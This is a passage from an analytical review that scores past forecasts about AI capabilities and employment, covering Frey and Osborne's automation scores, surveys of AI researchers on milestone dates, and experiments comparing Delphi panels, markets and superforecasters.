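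Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers explain the gap between the 9% estimate and Frey and Osborne's, although many readers took the lower figures as proof that these differences protect most jobs. The survey behind the 9% sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and covers a limited set of tasks, so it obscures real differences between occupations. Suppose half the workers in a group have jobs that score 95% and the other half have jobs that score 35%. Frey and Osborne would count half of the group as high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two halves, every worker scores about 65%, which is below the high-risk threshold, so none are counted.

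These estimates all use the Oxford labels except Cedefop's, which borrowed the general approach but used workers' own descriptions of their jobs. The range from 9% to 47% therefore mostly reflects how researchers grouped workers and where they set the cutoff for high risk. Even 9% would have been too high as a forecast of net job losses by 2026.

### Writers, programmers and other safe jobs

Some of the lowest scores went to work that language models can now do at least in part. Writers scored 3.8%, application developers 4.2%, mathematicians 4.7%, editors 5.5% and graphic designers 8.2%. Technical writers, however, scored 89% because the researchers had labelled their occupation as automatable. Language models can draft both manuals and magazine articles, so it is hard to see why technical writers should have been rated over 20 times as likely to face automation as other writers.

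Frey and Osborne partly predicted this, and their own assessment of the technology was more accurate than their model's output. They wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", and that algorithms might learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specifications. Language models learned to program in much this way. But Frey and Osborne's model based its score for developers on the nine ratings, including originality, on which developers' work rates highly.

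Researchers have since tested machines on abilities that were expected to be bottlenecks to automation. In 2013 Frey and Osborne used a subtle joke as an example of something a computer would struggle to produce. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes written by people. In another study they cite, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. They also report Anthropic's estimate that AI could do nearly 75% of computer programming tasks.

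A good test score doesn't mean a machine can do the whole job. Someone negotiating a contract has to build trust over weeks and answer for the result, which a questionnaire about emotions doesn't measure. The evidence against the creative bottleneck is stronger because people already use AI for the actual work. Writers, editors and mathematicians are among the 40 occupations with the highest Copilot scores.

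Employment in these occupations as a group has not shrunk so far, despite their exposure to AI. According to Broady and colleagues, jobs in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores increased by 4% from 2019 to 2024, while jobs in those with the lowest scores fell by about 1%. Employment of writers rose by 4%, that of editors fell by 1% and that of mathematicians, a very small occupation, fell by 16%. These figures stop in 2024, before companies used AI agents widely, and totals for all ages can hide the fall in hiring of young people that appears in US payroll records. Low automation-risk scores from 2013 were a poor guide to what AI could do, but they have not yet proved misleading about whether experienced workers would keep their jobs.

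### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

Ten years after their study, the pair asked whether they had underestimated automation's near-term effects, Fortune (2023) reported. They answered in a peer-reviewed article, *Generative AI and the future of work* (2024), concluding that generative AI had widened the range of work machines could do but would not cause widespread automation soon.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* summarises their reasons. Language models produce false statements that sound confident, so firms will mostly have a person check the output. Firms will also be slower to use AI where mistakes are serious or can't be undone. Remote jobs are more likely to be automated, and in-person communication skills will become more valuable. AI will make many jobs easier for people with lower skills, and creative workers may face more competition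 and lower pay even if they keep their jobs.

Frey and Osborne's comment piece *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023) lists the same three obstacles to automation that they named in 2013: creativity, complex social interaction and unstructured environments such as homes. They changed surprisingly little, given that AI systems could by then write essays and computer code on request. Their position on creativity is easier to defend if it means that AI cannot do creative work reliably without supervision, but that claim is narrower than the one behind the original scores.

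The prediction that people would stay involved has held up fairly well. Broady and colleagues report that most developers at the music streaming company Spotify no longer need to write code themselves and instead review what AI has written. The developers are still involved, but much of their former work is gone, and a score for full automation can't measure that change.

There are also faint signs of the pressure on pay. Average wages rose by 16% for writers and 14% for interpreters between 2019 and 2024, compared with averages of 21% to 26% in Broady and colleagues' three risk groups. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the whole difference. The prediction about remote jobs is harder to check, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home.

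The reappraisal changes the practical advice more than the estimate of risk. In 2013 Frey and Osborne concluded that workers would need to acquire creative and social skills to stay ahead of machines. If AI lets less skilled people produce acceptable text and images, creative skill alone offers less protection than it seemed to. A graphic designer, whose occupation was rated at 8% risk of automation, may then be threatened more by new competitors than by automation.

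## AI researchers' forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. They expected AI to do ten of the tasks scored below by 2026. AI could do six of the ten by each task's forecast year and failed at two. Whether it could do the other two is unclear. The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics, where AI did in 2025 and 2026 what they had not expected until around 2050 or later. They were too optimistic about tasks that need skilled hands.

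### Who answered, and what they were asked

The earliest of the four main surveys, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports the views of only 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than most about when human-level AI will arrive. When respondents imagined an extra $100 billion in funding, their predicted dates moved by only a few years.

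*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a broader survey from 2012 and 2013. The survey went to people from two AGI conferences, a conference on the philosophy of AI and a Greek association of AI researchers, and to the 100 most cited authors in the field. Enthusiasts replied at a much higher rate, 65% in the AGI group compared with 29% among the most cited authors, so the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. The AGI group's median date for human-level AI was 2040, ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors.

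For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to reply. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people at random at three AI conferences and asked what share of paid tasks AI could do.

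All four were one-round surveys. The dates below are the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of success.

| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | What AI had to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 | Unknown | Pass a Turing test, by talking like a person | 2040 |
| 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2061 |
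| 2018 | 164 | 40% | Do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, as well as a typical person | 2043 |

The 2016 survey produced the latest date partly because its definition was the most demanding. A machine that matched a typical person in most professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but it would not meet the 2016 one if a single surgeon or sculptor still did better.

None of these dates has passed, but some of the 2009 panel's forecasts already look too late. The panel expected AI to pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, and language models could do that by 2023. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. That result came 15 years before the panel's forecast for passing the Turing test, though a longer conversation with an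 expert questioner would be harder to pass.

In the 2016 survey, respondents' seniority and number of citations didn't predict the dates they forecast, but where they had taken their undergraduate degrees did. Those with degrees from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Since both groups published at the same machine learning conferences, the 44-year gap suggests that the dates came from general attitudes to technology as much as from knowledge of the field.

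### The 2016 milestones

Most surveys of AI researchers can't be scored yet because the dates they forecast are decades away. The list of 32 tasks is the exception, since respondents expected AI to manage 20 of them within ten years. They estimated when each task would be feasible. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which covers a repeat of the survey, defines a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to.

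The table counts a task as achieved in the year someone first publicly showed a system that did it, whether or not anyone used the system at work. Outsiders can't observe what a lab could do but hasn't done, so some achievements look slightly later than they were. For the three occupations at the end, the test is whether machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people.

A positive error means that AI arrived earlier than the researchers expected, and a negative one means that it was late.

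| Milestone | Median date | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, when Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker | +1 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Depends on the definition | +3, or −1 or worse |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, when Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 games | +5 |
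| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex | +3 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | About 2022, with OpenAI's Whisper | About +2 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | About 2023, with GPT-4 | About +1 |
| Serve phone-banking customers as well as staff do | 2024 | Not resolvable | n/a |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023, with GPT-4 | +3 |
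| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not yet due | n/a |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | 2025, with DeepSeekMath-V2 | +25 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, depending on the definition | +33, or not yet due |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Not by the end of 2025 | −4 or worse |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 | −2 or worse |
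| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026, judging by a half-marathon | +2 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due, off track | n/a |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due, off track | n/a |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due | n/a |

These are 14 of the 32 tasks and three of the four occupations. Most can be checked against a public contest, product or exam, so the selection favours tasks that AI has already done. Only 24 to 52 people considered each task, so an error of a year or two means little.

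Even so, the researchers did far better than the technology executives the World Economic Forum surveyed in 2015, who were wrong about 14 of the 15 changes that can be checked. Much of the difference arose because the executives had to predict how many people would buy and use a product, while the researchers only had to predict when someone could build it.

Some forecasts can be partly assessed before their dates arrive. Self-driving trucks carry freight on a few US highway routes, but truck drivers also work on city streets, in bad weather and at loading docks. Researchers educated in Asia expected machines to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2026, ten years earlier than researchers educated in North America did, and that was too early. In 2025 a surgical robot removed gallbladders from pig organs without human help. That is far from treating patients, but the forecast date for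 surgery is still 27 years away.

The bestseller forecast will always be hard to judge. The milestone is for AI to write a book *good enough* to make the bestseller list, but sales depend heavily on an author's fame and on marketing. A publisher might also prefer not to reveal that AI had written a book.

### Two verdicts that depend on the definition

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, in 2019. It ranked above 99.8% of active players and had beaten professionals in earlier matches. If that counts as reaching the milestone, the forecast was three years too late. But the full milestone required a system to win at least half its games against the best players while watching a video of the screen, as a person does. AlphaStar received information directly from the game. No system had reached the full milestone by the end of 2022, so by that standard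 the forecast was too early.

The theorem milestone is harder to judge. Its full wording requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and also to come up with the theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This work was certainly routine, and it was largely autonomous, since *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem. But people had supplied the roughly 4,000 problems.

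The researchers' forecast was 33 years too late if AI only has to prove the theorems, but the milestone may still be open if AI must also choose what to prove. The first reading seems fairer, because mathematicians have found these problems hard for decades and a proof of one is clearly publishable. Choosing a worthwhile question is a separate skill, and a survey would need a separate question to measure it.

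### Mathematics against laundry

The errors in the table seem to depend on the type of task. On the four language and programming tasks with an outcome date, AI succeeded about two years earlier than forecast on average. On the two mathematics tasks, it succeeded 25 and 33 years earlier than forecast. It was behind the forecasts on the laundry and LEGO tasks.

Distance could explain part of the gap, since the mathematics forecasts looked furthest ahead and had the most room for error. Comparing the time AI took with the time the researchers expected allows for this:

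| Task | Expected time from 2016 | Actual time | Actual as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 years | 7 years | 88% |
| History essay | 10 years | 7 years | 70% |
| Putnam contest | 34 years | 9 years | 26% |
| Publishable theorems | 43 years | 10 years | 23% |

Mathematics still stands out, so the length of the forecast isn't the whole explanation.

There is strong evidence that AI can match top students on the Putnam contest, a mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, while the best student scored 90. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a few months before DeepSeek's result, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which met the gold-medal standard.

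AI advances in research mathematics followed within about a year. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million reward.

Hardly anyone predicted this, even shortly before it happened. Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and had been more bullish than most, had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86. Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the advance in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

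Other experts were divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. If AI does solve one by then, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49, where lower is better. Both groups presumably knew the same published results, so they must have disagreed about what the results implied.

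AI probably improved quickly at mathematics in part because computers can check many answers and some whole proofs, so a model can attempt a huge number of problems in training and learn from which attempts succeed. A robot learning to fold shirts, by contrast, has to practice on real shirts or in a simulation that doesn't reproduce cloth exactly.

Robots could fold clothes by 2025, but more slowly than shop staff. They have had difficulty assembling LEGO for a similar reason, since they must find small pieces, turn them and press them together precisely. The Japanese panels were also too optimistic about household robots. Frey and Osborne had already named perception and manipulation as an obstacle to automation in 2013, before the researchers answered the survey.

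Researchers were too pessimistic about one physical task, running, and too optimistic about the two that involve handling objects. In April 2026 a two-legged robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, roughly seven minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, which no person has done on a road. Running repeats one movement thousands of times and needs no hands, which may explain the difference, although three tasks are too few to prove it.

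### Passing a test and doing the job

AI has improved much faster on tests than it has spread through workplaces. According to Todd, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. By April 2026, AI could also complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. Most forecasters had not expected this until the end of the year.

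By contrast, people used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, only slightly more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Todd adds that most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

The researchers' date of 2024 for phone banking looks reasonable for a scripted test, since language models can explain a bank's website or help to order a new card. But the milestone also requires that AI annoy customers no more than human staff do. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to replace 45 call-centre workers with a voice bot, and the workers' union said that calls had been increasing. One bank's failure doesn't show that nobody could build a good enough system, and no broad comparison of customers' irritation exists, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

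Predictions by well-known people follow a similar pattern. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of them by September 2026, and the only one that came true was about a test, the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four that failed were about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site tracks the most publicized predictions, so it probably makes forecasters in general look more optimistic than they are.

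The 2018 survey came closest to connecting AI's abilities with jobs. Its median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and expected the share to reach 40% in 2023 and 60% in 2028. These estimates of technical potential can't be scored, because nobody has tested AI on every paid task. They were cautious for their time. A year earlier, McKinsey had estimated that existing technology could take over about half of all working hours. Hours and tasks are different units, but the consultancy still rated AI's abilities much higher than AI researchers did.

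The 2018 answers are also slightly inconsistent. Respondents expected AI to be able to do 60% of tasks in ten years, but when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked them for a date, they gave only a 50% chance that it could do half of all tasks by then. Someone who expects 60% should think AI will more likely than not pass 50%. The order of the questions and the form of the answer seem to have changed the forecast.

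### All tasks or all occupations

The 2016 survey contains a much larger inconsistency. Most respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. A smaller, randomly chosen group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2138, 77 years later.

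The dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, the date for occupations should come first, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. But respondents were split at random into two groups of unequal size, so the groups' beliefs should have been about the same.

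Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a gap of about 70 years when they repeated the questions in 2023. They don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Respondents in the occupations group first considered truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
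- Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people in the occupations group may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- "Occupation" may bring to mind physical work, or the slow business of replacing staff, even though the question was about what machines could do.

The first explanation fits the answers well. In 2016, researchers put the automation of their own job 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. In 2023, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated, and AI has since advanced fastest in those fields. People may find it harder to imagine a machine doing everything a colleague does than to imagine it doing a task in the abstract.

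A subtler change of wording also affected the forecasts. Half of respondents were asked for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but in 2023 the first produced a forecast of 17 years until machines could do every task, and the second produced a forecast of 34 years. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

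These effects are larger than most real disagreements between experts. A newspaper could accurately have reported the 2016 survey as showing that machines would overtake people in 45 years or in 122. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives a median of 2073 for the combined task and occupation answers from 2023, but an average of two incompatible answers isn't obviously better than either.

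The milestone table's dates for truck driving, retail and surgery come from the occupations group, so they may be later than if researchers had considered the same work task by task. Earlier dates would have made the truck driving and retail forecasts even more over-optimistic.

### How the dates moved

AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two repeats used nearly the same questions as in 2016:

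| Year | Replies | Response rate | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey drew researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

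Before that, some researchers had moved their forecasts later. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019 and contacted some of the 2016 respondents again (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). This group's date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that different wording in the 2019 survey may account for part of the shift.

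Researchers were right to revise their forecasts after ChatGPT, which was important evidence. But a date that moved by 13 years in a single year never rested on firm knowledge of what remained to be invented. The respondents partly recognised this. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061 and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2025, so the 2061 date alone doesn't show how uncertain they were. The year 2025 passed without such machines, as a 10% forecast implies will usually happen.

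Forecasts for individual tasks changed differently from the headline forecast. In the version of the 2023 study published in a journal in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those in the original survey. Researchers had moved 15 tasks later and only three earlier. Those three, the bestseller, the Putnam contest and publishable theorems, were the ones they had originally put furthest away. In 2023 they expected the bestseller and the Putnam result by 2033 and the theorems in about 2045. These revisions were in the right direction, but the ones for mathematics were still much too small.

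Most of the 15 later dates are hard to defend. By the time of the 2023 survey, AI could already play poker and Atari games at the required level, transcribe speech, translate and write a school essay, yet researchers moved their forecasts for all of these further into the future. This is partly because respondents had to estimate how many years remained and couldn't enter a date in the past. Some may also have applied stricter standards after seeing AI's mistakes, and others may not have known what had been done outside their own specialty. The later dates for laundry and LEGO, however, were sensible corrections.

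In 2023 researchers also estimated that AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem from a list, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the 2024 survey as "sooner than we thought", but the median estimate for this question was later, at about 2054 in December 2024, Todd reports. The four-year delay may not be real, because the two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers. AI solved such a problem 21 months after December 2024.

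## Tests of panel methods and types of forecaster

In experiments, Delphi groups have usually made slightly better estimates than meetings or simple averages. AI specialists have predicted AI's recent progress better than superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), although both groups underestimated it. Almost none of this evidence comes from forecasts made ten years ahead, and very little of it concerns jobs.

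The forecasts of the 2010s can't show which method works best, because each group of forecasters answered different questions. Researchers can isolate a method's effect only by giving the same questions to groups that use different methods.

### Delphi against averages, meetings and markets

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments comparing Delphi groups with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

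Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010). They divided 227 students into 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked them ten questions with percentages as answers. For example, students estimated the share of Americans who were 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. The face-to-face groups met and agreed on an answer. In the nominal groups, students wrote down estimates alone, discussed them, then wrote down final ones. The Delphi groups exchanged estimates and comments by computer over two rounds. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts that paid out according to the correct answer, so the final price served as the group's estimate.

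| Method | Average error | Compared with meetings, over ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.6 points | Better on two, no clear difference on eight |
| Nominal groups | 5.9 points | Better on one, worse on one |
| Prediction markets | 7.1 points | Worse on three |
| Meetings | 7.2 points | n/a |

The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that clearly improved on the average of the students' first answers. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the markets did badly because traders couldn't explain why they were buying or selling. Meetings may have done unusually well, since the students had no boss present to defer to.

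This is weak evidence about forecasts of AI and jobs, because on an almanac question someone in the group may half remember the answer and the others can move towards it, which can't happen with the unemployment rate of 2030. On the other hand, Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when members know different things, as they would on a panel of AI researchers, labour economists and factory managers. Nobody has run that experiment with job forecasts. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory groups differ from real Delphi panels in expertise and in the feedback they receive, and think a well-run panel might do better.

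Markets may be at less of a disadvantage over longer periods. In a field experiment described in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, they did as well as Delphi on long-term problems, though a trader who bets on employment ten years from now has to wait that long to be paid. For a yes-or-no event, a market also produces a probability, which Pew's 48% was not. Readers can still misunderstand that probability. Graefe and Armstrong cite a 2008 news article that took a price of 80% to mean that 80% of traders expected the event.

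The simple average of a panel's forecasts is harder to beat than it looks, because individual errors often cancel out. Suppose unemployment is 6% and three people guess 3%, 5% and 10%. They miss by 2.7 points on average, but their average guess is exactly right. If they guess 8%, 10% and 15% instead, their average guess is 11%, which misses by 5 points, the same as their average individual miss. A panel gains nothing from averaging when everyone errs in the same direction, which is a real danger when the members have all read the same alarming study.

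### Wishful thinking and anchoring

Panel members can err in the same direction because they want the same future. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to developments they didn't want. The bias shrank over the rounds but didn't always disappear.

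Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, found no consistent bias of this sort in a large online Delphi for the European Union's research planning. Participants did not give earlier dates to developments whose desirability attracted more votes. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one study examined probabilities and the other dates. People may also come to like a development because they think it is coming, which would produce the same pattern as wishful thinking.

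Wishful thinking can't easily explain the panels' forecasts of job losses, whatever the size of the bias. Few people want mass unemployment, so the bias should have made these forecasts too low, but they were too high. It better explains the forecasts for household robots and driverless cars, which engineers would like to see and which they expected too soon.

Anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen, fits the job forecasts better. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists it among the biases that affect panelists' first estimates. Anchoring may have affected TechCast's experts, who saw an earlier unemployment forecast before giving their own. An organiser could test for this by showing the old forecast to only half of the panel.

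### What made older technology forecasts accurate

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared published forecasts on nine attributes. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

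The finding about horizon almost certainly applies to AI and jobs. The finding about method is less certain, because forecasters choose their methods to suit the problem. They extrapolate when they have a long series of past data, and quantities with such data may be easier to predict by any method. The finding about method also gives little support to models like McKinsey's, which calculate precisely but start from analysts' judgements about what machines can do.

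Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. The errors in the job forecasts of the 2010s were far more one-sided, so a general tendency to predict events too early probably doesn't fully explain them.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans made in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Of the studies of method, this is the closest to the problem of AI and jobs because it covers long horizons and social effects. Its main limitation is that it examines individual predictions from another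 era, not panels.

Computing seems to be easier to forecast than other technology. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reviews 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. Judges rated about 80% of those on computers and communication as correct, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, may have helped by giving forecasters a reliable trend to follow. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. This advantage helps in forecasting what AI will be able to do, but not how employers will respond.

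### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and published the results in 2005. On average the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

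Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, revised them as often as they liked and saw their Brier scores. Each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams, and most of them stayed accurate the following year. About an hour of training improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%.

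Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so the superforecasters' success is weak evidence of how well they would forecast ten years ahead. *AIA Forecaster (2025)*, a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily carry over from one field to another, although specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field.

Large crowds show similar strengths and limits. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some especially high-stakes areas.

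### AI specialists against superforecasters

The best direct comparison comes from a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast risks to humanity, tried to persuade each other and then revised their answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had settled by 2025.

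Four of them were about AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exams in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
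| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. The experts were clearly better, but both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% each time. AI did surprisingly well on all four questions, so anyone optimistic about AI would have scored relatively well, whatever their reasons.

The climate questions suggest that specialists may simply be optimistic about their own fields. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters on the AI questions,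 but there their forecasts were the more accurate ones.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about 1 standard deviation, more than five times that gap. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

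People who know about AI did better in other comparisons too. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of AI's scores on several tests, using Hypermind, a site that rewards accurate forecasters. The forecast for the MATH test in 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared later forecasts. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, ranked highest, followed by those of the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind's forecasters.

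Some of the experts' advantage came from knowing recent news. Early in the tournament, the superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on the MATH benchmark in 2024. At about that time, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7% to 50%. Experts who had heard about Minerva could give a much better forecast without any special insight into the future.

Metaculus's success on two tests was also not typical. Open Philanthropy found that the site's forecasts only narrowly beat chance in a larger tournament of AI questions. The forecasts showed no overall bias for or against AI progress, and those made about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated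 it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

In 2015, these results would have been a poor guide to choosing a panel to forecast employment. A forecaster who knew that AI would reach the gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025 would probably have predicted more unemployment than others did, and been less accurate. The Millennium Project's self-described AI experts made this kind of error.

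### Newer panels on AI and work

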